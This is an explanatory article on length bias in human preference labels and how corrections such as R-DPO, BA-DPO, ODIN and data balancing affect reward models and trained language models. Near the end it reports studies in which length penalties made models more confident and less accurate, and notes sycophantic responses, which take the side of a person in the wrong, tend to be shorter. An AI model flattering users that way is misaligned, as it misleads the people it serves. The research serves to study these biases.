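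| Why 69% choose the longer response | Average time when choosing the longer | Average time when choosing the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| They value length | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| They overrate length while reading | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| They lean towards the longer response before reading | 0.175 | 0.301 |
| They decide fairly, but sometimes record the longer by mistake | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Annotators who lean towards the longer response before they read choose it quickly and choose the shorter one slowly. About 100 timed labels would put this pattern nearly three standard errors from the first row. Recording mistakes are much harder to detect because they change the average time by only about 5%. Telling them from a real preference would take around 2,100 labels, even if developers knew the untilted average time exactly.

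These times cover only deciding, but an annotator's recorded time also includes reading. Longer texts take longer to read, and an annotator who skims will finish early for reasons unrelated to the strength of her preference. Developers would have to estimate reading time separately or compare only choices about the same pairs.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes response times as essentially free to collect and argues for using them mainly because each comparison then reveals more about a person's preferences, so fewer comparisons are needed. This is a good reason to record them, but if annotators give length too much weight as they read, developers will still learn the wrong reward, only from fewer labels.

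## What do length corrections achieve when the cause is unknown?

A length correction lowers the reward a model gives to longer responses. Suppose the labels tilt towards the longer response by c, and people truly value the extra length at t. A correction that subtracts k leaves a length bonus of c − k, which equals t only if k = c − t. With c = 0.8, the right correction is zero in World A, where people value length (t = 0.8), and 0.8 in World B, where they choose it by mistake (t = 0). Both worlds have the same labels, so whoever sets k is deciding how much of the tilt to treat as error.

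Correcting for half the length effect doesn't remove the need to decide what caused it. A correction of 0.4 is off by 0.4 whether the cause is annotator error or real preference. With β = 0.1, a miss of that size multiplies the odds between two answers by about 55 if training reaches the optimum.

### How each method sets the amount

Developers choose the size of a length penalty themselves. They either subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token or build the penalty into the training objective, as R-DPO does for direct preference optimisation.

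Other methods use the data to set the size of the correction. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a project that built Chinese preference data, randomly dropped pairs from part of its dataset until the longer response won half the time. If the longer response originally won a share w of the pairs, this subtracts log(w/(1 − w)) from the log-odds of choosing it in every comparison. The subtraction treats the whole average advantage of longer responses as error, even if they won because they were better.

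Suppose annotators make no errors and don't care about length. In half the pairs the longer response is better by 1, and in the other half the two are equally good. The longer response then wins 62% of the time, and balancing subtracts 0.47 from its score. A reward model that fits the balanced labels will predict that the longer of two equally good responses loses 62% of the time.

ODIN, a method from 2024, splits the reward into a length score and a quality score, which come from separate output layers (heads) of the same network. Developers discard the length score before they train the language model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) leaves the reward model unchanged, estimates the average reward for responses of similar length, and subtracts that average. If good answers tend to be longer, both methods can remove some of the reward for quality.

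To avoid this, Kim, Oh and Lee generate additional pairs that separate content from verbosity (*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*), but someone still has to decide how valuable the extra words are.

BA-DPO uses an explicit bias term, and how much of the tilt ends up there depends on the training set-up.

### BA-DPO with real annotators

Ferrara and colleagues tested BA-DPO on MultiPref, in which 227 annotators judged 10,461 comparisons, with four annotators per comparison. Dropping ties left 30,847 judgements. In 59% of these, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The table shows the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

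| Training method | Average answer, in tokens | Share of DPO's lengthening removed | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 0% | 0.126 |
| BA-DPO, one pooled bias | 341 | 45% | 0.019 |
| BA-DPO, average plus deviations | 335 | 51% | 0.001 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −0.040 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.088 |

DPO made answers 96 tokens longer. BA-DPO removed about half of that increase and R-DPO about three quarters, while SamPO, another length correction, made answers even longer. With an eight-billion-parameter model, DPO added 68 tokens. BA-DPO removed 46% to 50% of them, and R-DPO removed 89%.

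The token counts can't show which method stopped in the right place, because a shorter answer isn't necessarily a better one. The reward model that Ferrara and colleagues used as a judge couldn't show this either, because its scores for the larger models rose almost exactly in line with the length of their answers.

Ferrara and colleagues instead relied on the held-out gap. They measured how often the trained model's implicit reward agreed with annotators on new pairs that differed greatly in length, and subtracted its rate of agreement on pairs that didn't. A model that has learned the annotators' tendency to favor longer responses agrees with them more often on the first group, so its gap is positive. They read a gap near zero as a sign that the bias has gone, and R-DPO's negative gap as a sign that the model now prefers shorter responses.

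But zero is the wrong target for the gap in both worlds. Suppose quality gaps of −1, 0 and 1 are equally common, as in the earlier examples. A model with the true preferences would agree with 65.4% of the labels on pairs of equal length. On long–short pairs, it would agree with 69.9% in World A and 63.6% in World B. The correct gap is therefore 0.045 in World A and −0.018 in World B.

The World B figure is negative because the model ignores length and the annotators don't. R-DPO's gap of −0.040 may mean that it overcorrected for length, but a model with no length preference could also produce a small negative gap. If longer answers in MultiPref tend to be better, such a model's gap would be higher.

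### Why BA-DPO stops where it does

As in the experiment with names, the bias term learned faster than the language model and absorbed most of the tilt in the labels that both could fit. For the smaller model, its estimate settled between 0.77 and 0.81, below the 0.99 that would count every win of the longer response as bias.

The language model starts as a copy of the reference model, so it should end up favouring length about as much as the reference did, apart from what it learns about quality. Ferrara and colleagues call this anchoring to the reference, and write that choosing an anchor is "a normative decision", like choosing which attributes to treat as biases. They think the reference is the only sensible anchor for length, which has no obvious target rate.

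The reference model isn't neutral about length, though, because Ferrara and colleagues trained it to imitate the response that most annotators chose in each comparison. If annotators chose long responses by mistake, the reference model has already learned to write some long responses for that reason, and BA-DPO doesn't correct this.

The definition of a long response also limits what BA-DPO can remove. A response with 1.4 times as many words as the other doesn't count as long, so any tendency to favour it is learned as part of the reward. Counting every longer response as long would include 99.5% of the comparisons and leave almost none of equal length from which to learn quality. The tendency left uncorrected could explain some of the lengthening that remains, as could a real link between length and quality.

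### How much of the length effect is real preference?

Longer answers usually contain more information, and people might want the information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality of an answer into two parts:

- Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, which don't depend on length.
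- Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate from how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

The first judge was GPT-4, which preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones. But three copies of an answer pasted together, which added length but no information, lost to the original more often than they won, so GPT-4 was not simply rewarding the number of words.

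Human judges preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to AlpacaEval's standard reference answers 61.6% of the time, and its concise answers 10.8% of the time. When the references were similar in length to the answers, the figures were 56.0% and 29.6%. In log-odds, matching the lengths removed about half of the detailed answers' advantage and about 60% of the concise answers' disadvantage.

That gives a rough estimate of how much of these votes is associated with length. It doesn't show how much of that is error, because the longer references also contained more information. People may have wanted the extra information, or they may have overrated detail they would never use.

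The same test shows how a correction can move a score away from human votes. The concise answers had a win rate of 10.8% in human votes and 16.0% with GPT-4 as judge. The length-controlled win rate, which removes the estimated effect of length, was 35.2%. This correction removed real preference if the human votes are the standard, but it might have come closer to the truth if people wrongly marked concise answers down.

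Wen and colleagues found that human choices leaned much less toward longer responses. In their human-labelled training data, the chosen responses averaged 440 characters and the rejected ones 433. When GPT-4o chose between responses, the averages were 458 and 394. In the public-prompt part of their test set, the responses people chose were shorter on average than those they rejected (438 characters against 454). These averages don't separate length from quality, so they can't show what people would choose between two equally good answers.

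When Wen and colleagues balanced GPT-4o's labels by length, a reward model's agreement with human choices rose from 77.8% to 79.0% on public prompts, and from 74.3% to 76.8% on instructions collected from real users. Judged by those human choices, at least part of GPT-4o's length tilt was error. After they filtered GPT-4o's labels with a reward model trained on human labels, balancing made almost no difference, which suggests that the filter had already removed most of the harmful tilt.

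Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length for an answer depends on the question. They expect people to want a long answer when they ask for a simple explanation, but a short one when they ask what makes garlic taste spicy. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of human judgements about answers to questions, and measured how often each model's predictions differed from the labels.

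| Reward model | Overall agreement | Disagreement when the label favours the longer answer | Disagreement when the label favours the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call a comparison length-sensitive whenever the annotator chose the longer answer. After balancing or ODIN, disagreement with the labels on these comparisons more than doubled, and they conclude that the methods overcorrect. But any correction that weakens the reward for length will increase this disagreement, whether or not the labels are right.

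A perfect correction in World B would produce a similar pattern. With the three quality gaps used above, a model that learned the tilt would disagree with 23% of the labels favoring longer answers and 45% of those favoring shorter ones. A model with the true preferences would disagree with 40% and 30%. The correction would therefore lower overall agreement with the labels from 69.9% to 63.6% while making the model more accurate, so the fall in agreement on WebGPT can't show that the corrections removed real preference.

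Bu and colleagues' own method learns a length score and a quality score, with an extra output that sets the weight on the length score according to the prompt. With all three base models they tried, this predicted the labels better than balancing or ODIN, which suppress the effect of length on every prompt. With two of the models, however, it did slightly worse than no correction. Annotators' errors, like their preferences, could also vary by prompt, for instance if they skim long explanations but read short factual answers in full.

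The method also produced better language models, as judged by GPT-4o. The model trained with it beat the uncorrected model in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%, while the model trained on balanced data won 25% and lost 45%. The balanced model's answers were less than half as long as the uncorrected model's. GPT-4o tended to choose longer answers in Wen and colleagues' data, so this bias could explain some of the balanced model's losses.

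### When a correction clearly goes too far

The mathematics questions in *One Bias After Another* provide a standard that doesn't depend on how much people value length. For each question, the researchers collected a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. They had a language model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words and checked whether reward models still preferred them to the incorrect ones.

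An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when that answer was longer. Several newer models chose it less often when it was longer, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and the researchers suggest that this introduced a bias against verbosity. The comparison doesn't show that the curation caused the bias, because the old and new models also differ in other ways.

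The researchers could reduce length bias in either direction. They found the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for long and short correct answers, then removed that component before the model calculated its score. This worked because they already knew length shouldn't affect the choice between a right and a wrong answer.

### Why benchmark scores can't certify a correction

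Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as the RewardBench benchmark. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. But developers use the reward model to train a language model, whose responses can be very different from those in the benchmark.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that scores on such a benchmark can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction, true reward and benchmark, and differ only in the reference model. Any score computed on the benchmark is the same in all four cases, even one that uses the true reward of each response, but training leads to four different outcomes.

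The proof uses a simple setting in which the features of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Suppose a correction removes a length reward of g per 100 words. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, the average of any other quantity z then changes by

−g · Cov(z, length)/β,

where Cov(z, length) is the covariance across the reference model's responses, with length in hundreds of words. If the reference model's confident answers tend to be short, the correction makes the trained model more confident. If its good answers tend to be long, the correction lowers the true reward. The next table gives an example with g = 0.1 and β = 0.1.

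| Covariance of true reward with length | Covariance of confidence with length | Change in true reward | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | Successful correction |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | Improvement with a new bias |
| +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Shift to another bias |
| +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark responses come from elsewhere, so none of these covariances affects the benchmark score.

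This problem is separate from the ambiguity in the labels. Someone who knew the true reward of every benchmark response could still approve a harmful correction. The theorem proves that such cases exist. It doesn't show how often they occur or that benchmark scores are useless in practice.

Lamparth and colleagues retested *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* with five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became negative for all four of the newer reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than the original correlation.

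Only those correlations within a prompt matter when a reward model picks the best of several answers. With the correction, the length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers rose for two reward models and fell for two others. For one model, accuracy on mathematics questions fell by 3.6 percentage points.

### Shorter answers, more confident answers

Lamparth and colleagues tested how a length penalty affects the training of a three-billion-parameter language model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ.

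| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and any change in the model's tendency to give in to the user was not statistically significant.

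Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as a shift from one bias to another. A model penalized for length can save words by dropping its hedges, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty raised confidence and lowered accuracy. But this doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the drop in accuracy, because the model may also have left out reasoning or facts that helped it answer.

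The penalty had a comparable side effect on MultiPref. When Ferrara and colleagues ran R-DPO at its published strength, four times the strength used for the results given earlier, the average answer shrank to 138 tokens. But the share of answers with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO and 58% in the reference model.

Sycophancy could increase in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Controlling for model and prompt, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A reward for brevity would therefore tend to favour them, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

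Few researchers check for side effects like these. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none gave enough evidence to certify a successful correction. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though two of those falls appeared only in the survey's retests. Twelve reported that the trained model improved, but not what happened to a stated list of other biases. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether training on the corrected reward improved the model. None measured the confidence of the trained model's answers.

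### Testing the trained model

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing the trained models can distinguish these outcomes. Developers train one model with the correction and one without, then compare the true reward and the other biases in their responses. If the true reward rises and no other bias changes, the correction worked. If the true reward falls, developers can use the other biases to tell whether the correction overshot or shifted the problem to another bias.

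They recommend short training runs, or having the reward model choose the best of several answers, with at least two reference models from different families. Developers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. These checks can miss a shift to a bias that nobody measured, and comparing averages can miss a change that makes some answers much more confident and others less so.

The proof also assumes that developers can measure the true reward and know which features are biases. Developers can use accuracy as a proxy for the true reward on trivia questions, but they have no such measure for advice about sleep. BA-DPO shortened the average MultiPref answer from 385 tokens to about 340. Developers could test whether the shorter answers were more confident or used more Markdown, but they couldn't tell whether the answers were better without knowing how much people valued the roughly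 45 tokens that were lost.
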